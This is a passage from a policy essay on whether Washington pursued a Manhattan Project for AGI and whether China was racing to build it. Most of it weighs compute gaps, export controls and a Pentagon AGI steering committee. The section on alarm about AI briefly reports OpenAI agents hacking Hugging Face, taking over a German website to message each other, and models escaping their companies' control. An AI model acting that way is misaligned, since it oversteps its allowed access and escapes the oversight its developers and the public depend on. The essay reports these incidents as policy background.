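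There is no evidence that the work changed with the name. The October winners were doing the same kinds of science as the July ones, and none of their projects, as described, requires superintelligence in the usual sense. The mission had expanded during the year to include more agencies and quantum computing, but that expansion began before the September order.

The new label makes the mission sound much more like the programmes that Aschenbrenner and the Commission wanted. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, on the White House website, says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and calls the Genesis Mission its flagship initiative for science. A foreign official who took those words literally might think that the United States had started a national superintelligence project in November 2025. The public list of awards, which includes work on geothermal energy and crops,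 would probably correct that impression. But if the government started such a project, other countries would have more trouble telling it apart from the programmes that already use the name.

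## Whether China was racing to build AGI

Most of the proposals for a national AGI project assumed that China was also racing to build AGI. That could mean that Chinese companies wanted AGI, that the government wanted it, that the government was running a crash programme to build it, or that China was close behind the United States in capability. A company can want AGI without government support, and a country can be close behind because its engineers are good at copying. Only a crash programme would make China the kind of rival that Americans thought Germany was during the Second World War.

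Jacob Helberg of the US-China Commission told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, but he did not explain what he meant. Tong quotes him in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* as saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That is a reason to worry about a race but not evidence of one, and the Commission's report gave no evidence either.

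### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies did want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that "our destination is AGI" (Chan 2026, *Does China care about AGI?*). He used the English abbreviation, which is less ambiguous than the usual Chinese term. DeepSeek also had no outside investors to impress, so this was probably more than a sales pitch. Yang Zhilin, who runs the start-up Moonshot AI, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years".

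Other executives disagreed. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", quotes Robin Li of the search company Baidu as saying that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to reach it.

The evidence about companies has become stronger since then. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that AGI was the company's "ultimate goal". That autumn he gave a 25-minute presentation on how AI would go beyond AGI to a self-improving superintelligence, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but mostly not in superintelligence.

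### What the government means by "general AI"

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, the plan mentions AGI once, in a line about mathematical models and theories. It focuses much more on using AI in the armed forces and in industries such as manufacturing, healthcare and transport. An "AI megaproject" from the same period spent only about $300 million across dozens of small research projects.

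The best evidence in late 2024 that the Chinese state was interested in AGI was a Politburo meeting in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. At the meeting, China's top leaders stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. An article in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, then explained the term by contrasting it with AI that can do only one kind of task. Chan and ChinaTalk both take this to mean that the leaders meant something fairly ordinary.

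The article fits that reading less well than they suggest. In Chan's translation, it also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can draw inferences "in a human-like way". A government that wants such a system is seeking something quite close to AGI, even if it is in no hurry to build it.

China's spending suggests it was in little hurry to build AGI. When the industry ministry included "AGI" in a funding round, it called for projects to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse.

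Official policy since then has focused on adoption. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 sets targets for using AI in science, industry and public services, and does not refer directly to AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan.

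In April 2026, Chan (2026) testified to the House select committee on China that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. In his newsletter, he suggests that officials doubt whether today's methods lead to AGI. He also thinks many people in China expect the country to catch up quickly if the United States builds AGI first, as Chinese companies did with electric cars. His examples of this expectation come from scientists at a conference, so they are weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

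Luong had come to a similar view in March in the Commission's own paper on industrial data and open models (models anyone can download).

But wide adoption and AGI may be less separate than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describing a route to AGI in which an AI acts in the physical world and learns from the results. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues in *Wuhan's AI Development* that the city's real-world uses of AI support a national effort to develop general AI. On this view, a robot making car parts in a Wuhan factory also contributes to AGI research. Some officials may believe that, but it would be a slow route for a country trying to reach AGI first.

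The tone also changed in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article may represent only the journal's view, and it treats superintelligence as a danger rather than a national goal. But it shows that at least some people close to the Chinese leadership had considered superintelligence.

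### The crash programme

In late 2024 there was no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to bring money, chips and researchers together. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year for everything from chips to robots and new materials. Stargate's backers intended to spend over four times as much each year on data centres for a single company.

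According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies and agencies added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters as large as the biggest then in use. But the chips were spread across smaller sites, and many sat idle. In February 2026, Chan saw no sign that the government was taking data centres from Alibaba or Tencent to pool their computing power.

The Chinese government was also willing to slow its companies down. Baidu demonstrated a chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulations and a licence before releasing it to the public.

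Beijing's caution about American chips is perhaps the strongest evidence that China was not racing to build AGI. When Nvidia's H200 chip became available to Chinese buyers, officials tried to balance imports against support for domestic chipmakers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. A government that thought AGI was two years away would probably have bought as many as it could, and any worry that Washington would cut off the supply would have been a reason to buy them sooner.

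China does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, and Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the machine that prints the finest circuits, although commercial use is probably years away. Chips from this programme could help China build AGI, but they would be just as useful for phones and missiles. The programme shows that the Chinese government can organise a national push, and that so far it has chosen to do so for chips.

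### DeepSeek's R1 in Washington

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, two months after the Commission's report. It performed almost as well as the best American models, even though export controls kept the most advanced chips out of China. One reason was a design called "mixture of experts", which needs less computing because it uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Luong credits R1 with making large versions of this design popular in open models, though DeepSeek did not invent it.

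Many people in Washington treated R1 as confirmation of a race. Randall Schriver of the Commission told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. Others could have concluded that the controls had failed. Both conclusions are about China's capability, and R1 did provide new evidence about that.

It was weak evidence of a state programme, though. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had paid for all its work. The Chinese government took a greater interest afterwards, and within weeks Liang had met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. But hardware makers such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. In his annual report, which he had reportedly discussed with Liang, Li later promised wider use of large models and "AI-enabled phones and computers".

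R1 may have mattered more to Chinese investors. Allen Zhu, a prominent venture capitalist who had called believers in AGI "delusional", said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. R1 therefore helped increase both American alarm about Chinese AGI and Chinese interest in AGI in early 2025.

### How far behind China was

The available estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind the frontier. In April 2026 a US government testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed it by about eight months. VandeHei reports a consensus that the gap is about half a year, but warns that there is no reliable way to measure it.

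The gap in computing power is much wider. The first two rows below use figures that Luong collected, and the others use Epoch AI's estimates.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by leading AI and cloud companies, 2025 | At least $350 billion | Less than $40 billion | About 9 to 1 |
| Operations used to train the largest publicly known language model of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) | 33 to 1 |
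| One large data centre, late 2026, in H100 equivalents | About 1 million (Abilene, Texas) | 81,000 (Horinger, Inner Mongolia) | 12 to 1 |
| AI chip output, 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | About 200 to 1 |
| AI chip output, 2028 forecast | Nvidia | Huawei | About 100 to 1 |

Bank of America's higher estimate of Chinese spending would put the spending ratio closer to 4 to 1. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, when the largest data centre in the world may have 26 times as many.

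The chip ratios combine two of Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia's supply of the high-speed memory that AI chips need is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. These ratios exaggerate the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Huawei supplies only about a fifth of the Chinese market. Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad.

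If companies increase their largest training runs fourfold a year, a 33-fold gap equals about two and a half years of growth. Yet Chinese models were only six to eight months behind. Chan attributes part of the difference to efficient engineering and part to "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on Chinese models in American businesses. The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation and say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Chan agrees that this is serious but thinks it can't explain all the progress, since Chinese researchers also publish original work that American researchers respect.

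The committees' chairmen write that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is Zhipu's newest open model. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. A five-month lag isn't very different from a six-month one. The more serious problem is that anyone can download the Zhipu model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

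The chairmen also describe a different contest from Helberg's. In their account, the United States is racing to build superintelligence, while Beijing uses "stolen intelligence to close the gap" and then sells cheap models to make other countries dependent on it. A company that learns mostly from its competitors' models can stay close behind them but will struggle to reach AGI first. The report's classified annex could contain evidence of a more ambitious Chinese effort.

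If AI research becomes automated, the computing gap could matter more than the gap between today's models. A Chinese company with a model as good as OpenAI's but a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many automated researchers and experiments. Americans who believe Aschenbrenner's forecast can take some comfort in this, unless the Chinese company finds a much more efficient method.

### The case for assuming surprise

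Supporters of a race can reply that secret programmes leave little public trace. In 1944, no public policy document announced the Manhattan Project. Chinese leaders can also keep their discussions private more easily than American leaders can. ChinaTalk's Believer suggests that Chinese officials speak calmly about AI competition because they don't want to alarm Washington.

There were a few hints of greater ambition. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a podcast host who visited Beijing in 2024 and met investors and technologists. He reported "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and said there were national plans to build the necessary data centres and chips. But this was one visitor's account of private conversations, and he said he couldn't reveal much about them.

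R1 also seemed to support Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time. If a commercial product could surprise American officials, they could presumably miss something a Chinese agency was trying to hide.

The Chinese government might not need its own programme to build AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba already want to build it, and the government has a great deal of power over them. It could let them do the research at their own expense, then take control once one of them was close. American analysts who had correctly judged for years that Beijing was not pursuing AGI might then have only weeks to notice the change.

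This is a good argument for watching China closely and expecting new methods to appear without warning, but a weaker one for a Manhattan Project. R1 was a surprise about what a small company could do with limited chips, not evidence that the state was hiding a large programme. Besides the expense, an American crash programme that assumed the worst could persuade China to start its own.

### Telling concealment from absence

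The lack of evidence is more reassuring if a secret programme would be hard to hide. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China has one. If such a programme would stay hidden half the time, finding no trace of it should lower that estimate to about 11%. If it would stay hidden 95% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 19%. Kuiken's argument works only if a programme would be almost that easy to hide.

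Public statements can't show whether China was racing to build AGI, because a government might talk about using AI in factories and hospitals whether it had no AGI programme or was hiding one. Large data centres are better evidence. Everyone the Harrises asked thought an American project would use too much electricity to hide from China, and a Chinese project would be hard to hide for the same reason. Epoch AI estimated the size of the Horinger site partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment.

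But images don't reveal what the chips inside are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without better information, for example from rules requiring sellers to identify their customers. A small team with a clever method could also work without a giant data centre. Secrecy is therefore much more plausible for a research breakthrough than for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

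In February 2026 Chan listed three signs that would suggest China was racing to build AGI: importing as many advanced American chips as possible, centralising its computing power and no longer releasing its best models openly. He saw none of them at the time.

China has since moved somewhat toward secrecy. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. In July, Chinese officials discussed with leading companies whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed treating leaks of the technology as possible national security offences, according to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026).

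On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft was milder than the July discussions had suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it exempts access through websites and apps, as well as technology that is already public, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says the heads of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models.

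Travel restrictions and export controls are weak evidence of a hidden AGI programme, because a government might also adopt them to protect a valuable industry from American competitors. Stronger evidence would be several changes that are hard to explain commercially. For example, DeepSeek might stop publishing, its best researchers might disappear from conferences, and Alibaba's cloud customers might lose access to chips that had been moved to a new site with no obvious commercial purpose. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but American intelligence agencies would have good reason to worry if all of them happened within a few months.

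## Why the idea appealed in Washington and how far it got

People in Washington talked about a national AGI project much more than they worked on one. By December 2026 Congress had not created or funded such a project, and there is no sign that any member had introduced a bill for the Commission's programme. The closest thing in law was a Pentagon committee to study AGI. But the government took smaller steps towards most of what people had meant by a Manhattan Project.

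### What the government did

| Demand | Closest federal action by December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Funds for AI in science, mostly from existing budgets | An appropriation for building AGI |
| Priority over supplies | Defense Production Act decisions on grid equipment | Any publicly known DX rating for the AI industry |
| Central control | Temporary limits on who could use some new models; a voluntary accord with six companies | An official in charge of the companies' research |
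| Secrecy | A law requiring security guidance against theft and sabotage | Guarded sites and compulsory vetting of researchers |
| A race with China | Export controls, official speeches and a study of rivals' work on AGI | A government project in the race |

On 17 December 2024, four weeks after the Commission's report, a House task force on AI led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu published a report of 253 pages and 15 chapters (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The task force's members wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to the law firm Steptoe, and made more than 80 recommendations, but they did not recommend a national AGI programme. One of their principles was to identify which AI issues are actually new. That encourages Congress to deal with AI one problem at a time, often under existing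 laws, whereas the Commission wanted a single crash programme.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Like the Commission, the administration treated AI as a race, but it relied on private companies to win it. The plan covered innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and did not set up a government programme to build AGI.

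On supplies, Trump used the Defense Production Act, as the Commission had proposed, but a different part of it. In April 2026 he issued determinations under section 303, which lets the government buy equipment, promise to buy it or help pay for new production. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains that the administration considered shortages of grid components a threat to national defence. A DX rating would only have changed the order in which customers got transformers. Section 303 money could help a factory make more of them, which would be slower but better for the other customers.

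The determinations came with no budget. ENR, an engineering magazine, reported that they named no projects, amounts or dates for awards, whereas an earlier Biden programme for heat pumps had $250 million. In August the U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026) set out how the department handles priority ratings, including for the contractors that run its laboratories. Those procedures could help a laboratory get equipment sooner, but they are much more limited than a DX rating for the whole AI industry.

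The government relied on voluntary cooperation for most of its influence over the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The approach was close to the industry-led evaluation his allies had proposed in their July 2024 draft order. The accord leaves room for future laws, but for now a company that breaks it mainly risks embarrassment and Trump's anger.

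Congress did a little more about security. The defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft and sabotage, according to Lawfare. The Harrises had wanted the agency to start helping companies immediately. Guidance is useful to companies that want to follow it, but it doesn't screen researchers or physically secure data centres.

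### The Pentagon's AGI committee

The same defence act created the committee on AGI. Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill on 31 July 2025 for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Congress passed the proposal in December as section 1535 of the act, under the name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but the committee's duties still included AGI.

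The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly lead the committee. Its other members, listed in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), include the armed services' second-ranking officers and the Pentagon's heads of research, intelligence and budgets. This is a very senior group for a subject that many people in Washington had considered science fiction a few years earlier.

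Congress gave the committee extensive study and planning work but almost nothing to build. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and to write a policy for military use of systems more advanced than any that exist. It must also consider whether people could still override such systems and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

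Another of its duties is to assess what America's adversaries are doing with AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI. Congress ordered this assessment but did not order the race to AGI that the Commission recommended in 2024. The Commission could have asked for such an assessment before making that recommendation.

The act never defines AGI. This matters less here than in the Commission's recommendation, because no company's contract depends on whether a model qualifies as AGI, but it could still make the committee's findings hard to use. If one general thinks AGI means a reliable office assistant and another thinks it means a machine that can outwit every human strategist, they could agree on a forecast date while expecting very different things.

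The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about its work. His *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) stresses the committee's importance for competition with China. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, examine China's security practices and work out what sabotage of frontier models might look like. The last request shows that the subject of *Superintelligence Strategy* had reached at least one senator's office, though Banks may not have got it from that paper.

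There has been little public news of the committee since then. The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months and requires a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

The steering committee is only weak evidence that a project will follow, because many government committees study a subject and then disband. Aschenbrenner might reply that the Manhattan Project also began with slow official inquiries, years before Groves took over. The committee could be a similar early stage, and its authority expires during the period when he expected The Project to start.

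Some members of the House wanted more preparation. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon to "study and prepare for" what AGI would mean for national security, rather than build it.

### The coalition on China

There are at least five plausible reasons why a national AGI project appealed to people in Washington. Several could be true together, but they imply different supporters and different next steps from those supporters.

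One possible explanation for the idea's appeal in Washington is that Congress already had a bipartisan coalition on China, with committees and staff looking for the next area of competition. If that explains the appeal, people who worked on China should have taken up the idea more readily than people who worked on AI, and they should have turned to the measures they already used against China.

The two reports of late 2024 both came from bipartisan groups that wanted the United States to lead in AI. The Commission, which focuses on China, called for a race to AGI, while the House task force, which was set up to study AI, did not. This difference fits this explanation, though two reports are a small sample and the task force had a much broader assignment.

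The coalition was still active in 2026. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes bipartisan support at a June hearing for keeping the American lead in AI. In November, two House committees reported on Chinese AI models, and the chairmen's foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compared the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. Members who remember that expense understandably want to act early this time.

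The committees' recommendations were also familiar: an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, better records of where Chinese models are used, more sharing of threat information, and penalties for illicit copying. These are sensible responses to a supplier that Congress doesn't trust, and they don't depend on AGI.

The Commission's other recommendations show that the AGI programme was the kind of proposal it readily made. In 2025, it proposed binding multiyear contracts for products made with biotechnology, much like the contracts it had wanted for AI companies. Its proposal that year closest in practice to the Manhattan Project was a drone factory that the government would own and a contractor would operate, as DuPont had operated the wartime plant at Hanford.

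The coalition's main weakness as an explanation is that it seems to predict more success than the idea had. A group that could pass laws on Chinese investment should have been able to get at least a small budget for AGI if it had really wanted one. Agreeing that America should stay ahead is easy because it commits no money and nobody in Congress wants China to win. The same members wouldn't necessarily agree on how many billions to spend or which companies should get them. The coalition better explains why the Commission's proposal got a polite hearing than why it took the form of a Manhattan Project.

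### A few people in the right places

The idea may instead have had only a handful of serious supporters, who happened to be in positions to put it into official documents. If so, each document should be traceable to particular people, and there should be little sign of wider demand.

Much of the record fits this account. Kuiken said he had proposed the AGI programme to the Commission himself, and he had moved from the Senate to a think tank and an AI company's advisory council. The steering committee began as one senator's bill and became law in under five months. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counts the committee among its policy wins in the defence act, and says it helped keep a neighbouring section in the act through the final negotiations. That section sets up a Pentagon team to develop standards and tests for AI models, according to the Congressional Research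 Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

A small group can succeed this way because official documents often combine many proposals that are approved together. The 12 commissioners approved hundreds of pages with one vote. House and Senate negotiators published the final defence bill on 7 December 2025, and it was law by 18 December. A member who cared about military pay or shipbuilding was unlikely to vote against the whole bill because of a study committee. So neither vote is good evidence of how many people in Congress wanted the government to prepare for AGI, let alone build it.

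But the proposal was missing from the Commission's public list a year later, though it may have moved to the classified annex. If Kuiken had enough influence to make AGI the first listed recommendation, he should have been able to keep it on the list. Perhaps he changed his mind, or perhaps his colleagues had gone along with the idea once and didn't care enough to repeat it. Either way, the proposal had no organised group that would keep pushing for it.

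Personal connections seem to explain how AGI got into particular documents. They explain less well why so many other people used the Manhattan Project comparison, since Aschenbrenner, the drafters of the Trump order and the commissioners could all have thought of it independently.

### Power, permits and contracts

AI companies stood to gain electricity, quicker permits and federal contracts from a national effort. If commercial interest was the main reason for the idea's appeal, one would expect the government to have adopted the parts that profited the companies and left out the parts that gave officials control.

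That is roughly what happened, at least until June 2026. The administration sped up reviews for data centres and let private companies lead. Section 303 also includes "purchase commitments", the kind of promise OpenAI had requested for energy projects in November 2024. The companies got much less direct funding than they had asked for, but the government also didn't put a general in charge of what they trained.

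The benefits went well beyond AI companies, however. New transformers would help any utility with an ageing grid. One of Trump's determinations supported coal mines, coal transport and coal-fired power stations. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that the determination cites the electricity needs of AI. Energy companies could use AI to justify asking for things they would have wanted anyway, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

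A company can also benefit from a policy without having caused it. OpenAI asked for help with the grid and the administration later provided some, but Trump had wanted more American energy production for other reasons. Meeting records, or language copied from a company's paper into an order, would be much better evidence of influence than a similarity between what the company requested and what the government did.

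Industry interests don't explain the Commission's advice as well. Its 2025 proposal to let China rent advanced chips but not buy them would have taken customers from Nvidia. American cloud companies might have gained, but they would have had to check their customers and report suspicious activity. A commission that simply did what AI companies wanted would probably have left out those requirements.

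The companies asked for some of the government support that a Manhattan Project for AGI would have brought, but not for the project itself. Commercial interest explains fairly well why they wanted permits and purchase promises, but it also gave them a reason to oppose Aschenbrenner's version.

### A comparison everyone knows

Most members of Congress don't know how companies train AI models. The comparison with the Manhattan Project gives them a story they already know, in which scientists get enough money, work hard and build the bomb before Germany. It also makes a large public programme seem less like an expensive experiment, because the original project worked.

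If this was a large part of the appeal, we would expect people to have applied the phrase "Manhattan Project" to quite different plans, and to have used it most when their own plans were vague. Within a year and a half, people used it for military technology, AGI and scientific research, which fits the first expectation.

There is also some evidence that the Manhattan Project comparison partly replaced the plan that the proposal needed. When the Commission recommended an AGI programme, it made the comparison but gave no agency, cost or deadline. A year later, its quantum recommendation was much more specific and did not mention the Manhattan Project. However, the commissioners might just have learned from criticism of their first attempt, or known more about quantum computing.

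Wellerstein was already complaining in 2013 that people wanted a Manhattan Project for everything, and Congress had not tried to build AGI then. The phrase alone therefore can't explain the new interest in 2024. Something else had to make AI seem urgent before the Manhattan Project could serve as a model for what to do about it.

The phrase "Manhattan Project" also has the disadvantage of reminding people of secrecy and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and some officials preferred a comparison to the Moon landing. Rounds wanted a committee that could pass Congress, so his bill described a modest set of studies, and the final version removed AGI from the committee's name. A dramatic comparison attracts attention, but a provision may have a better chance of getting into a defence bill if it sounds dull.

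### Alarm about AI itself

The speed of AI progress may have frightened people in Washington, which would explain why the proposals appeared after GPT-4 and not ten years earlier. This also fits Aschenbrenner and the Harrises, who had talked to AI researchers and found many of them worried. But if fear alone explained the idea's appeal, support for a national project should have grown as AI became more powerful and more alarming.

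Alarm about AI had grown by September 2026. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and turned a German website into a message board for one another. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI's staff were "deeply concerned" about how hard its new model was to monitor. If fear of AI progress naturally led to a Manhattan Project, we would expect one to have begun in 2026.

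Yet the proposals went in other directions. During the Senate's summer break, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. In October, Baird (2026) called for a bipartisan commission of public and private members in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. She considered Congress unprepared and wanted some steps immediately, including independent reviewers inside AI companies. Despite her concern about AI's dangers, she also wanted to protect the American lead.

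The 2024 proposals mostly came from a fear that China would get AGI first, which is a reason to build it faster. People who fear that nobody will be able to control AGI have a reason to slow down, or at least to test it first. The incidents of 2026 involved American models escaping the control of American companies, and beating China would not have prevented them.

Many officials feel both fears at once, and the Pentagon committee has to study both China's possible pursuit of AGI and whether a commander could override an American system. The government's sudden restrictions on new models in June show that alarm could produce forceful action within weeks, though keeping some models from users is very different from building a bigger one.

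Alarm therefore helps explain why people paid attention to AGI, but it doesn't explain well why some of them wanted a government race. The China coalition is a better explanation for that. Together, the two probably account for most of the Commission's recommendation, which Kuiken initiated and the famous comparison to the Manhattan Project made easy to understand. This is an inference from what people wrote and did, since nobody appears to have systematically asked members of Congress what they thought of the idea.

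### Why support did not become a programme

Even a member of Congress who supported the idea would have had trouble explaining why taxpayers should pay for something that companies were already financing themselves. In 2026, five companies planned to invest several times what a project on the wartime scale would cost. A supporter could argue that public money would buy safety or control, but the Commission had asked mainly for speed, which private investors were already paying for.

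The administration also liked having companies in the lead. At the signing of the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had wanted stronger rules, also signed but called the accord only "a start". None of this suggests that the White House wanted someone to direct AI development for the government, as Groves directed the Manhattan Project.

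The AI companies also did not want any official to have the power to merge them. They were willing to sell the government computing and models, and some accepted testing, but in a merger they would have lost their independence and probably much of their value. An official who wanted a merger would have needed either their consent or a law that nobody had proposed.

Trump was less opposed to government ownership than these facts might suggest. On 5 June 2026 he said a partnership in the AI revolution "would be a beautiful thing". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as open to partial government ownership of AI companies, an idea he shared with Sanders. Three days later the free-market R Street Institute replied in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every big technological change brings calls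 for political control in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth.

But the government could own part of a company without running its research. If it held a tenth of OpenAI's shares, taxpayers would get a tenth of any dividends, but OpenAI's managers would still decide what to train. A larger stake, or one with special voting rights, could give officials control. Trump's remark shows he had no strong objection in principle to the government taking a stake, which matters because a future administration might need only a crisis to go further.

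The administration's preference for private leadership looks like the easiest of the three obstacles to overcome. A week after Trump's remark, his government forced a leading American AI company to withdraw its newest models because of one model's hacking ability. Officials who were willing to do that might also take over a laboratory if something much worse happened. The money would be harder to replace, because Congress would have to vote for it.

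### Using the name without the programme

The government adopted the language of a national AGI project much faster than any part of the work. Trump compared the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project and later, in September 2026, ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Basu reports that Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law.

The Pentagon followed in November by renaming its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the mission stayed the same and that existing programmes and requests for bids would continue. The office still mostly does ordinary AI work, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, writes that some experts considered the new term "more aspirational than accurate". The head of the office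 sits on the steering committee that is supposed to consider AGI, though the law still uses the official's old title.

That makes names a bad guide to what the government is doing. Better tests are whether Congress has voted money to build AGI, whether the programme can get scarce equipment ahead of other buyers, and whether someone has the authority to direct the researchers. The Genesis Mission has an official in charge, but its goal is scientific discovery and it has little money of its own. The June restrictions on new models involved more federal power over AI companies than anything in the Genesis order, and the case for them did not depend on comparing AI to the bomb.

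The steering committee's report in January 2027 could provide better evidence. It must cover the funding, people and infrastructure the Pentagon would need for advanced AI. If it recommends buying models from several companies and testing them carefully, the government will still be a customer. If the deputy secretary asks Congress for tens of billions of dollars and a secure site for training a military AGI, Aschenbrenner's forecast will look much stronger, whatever the programme is called.
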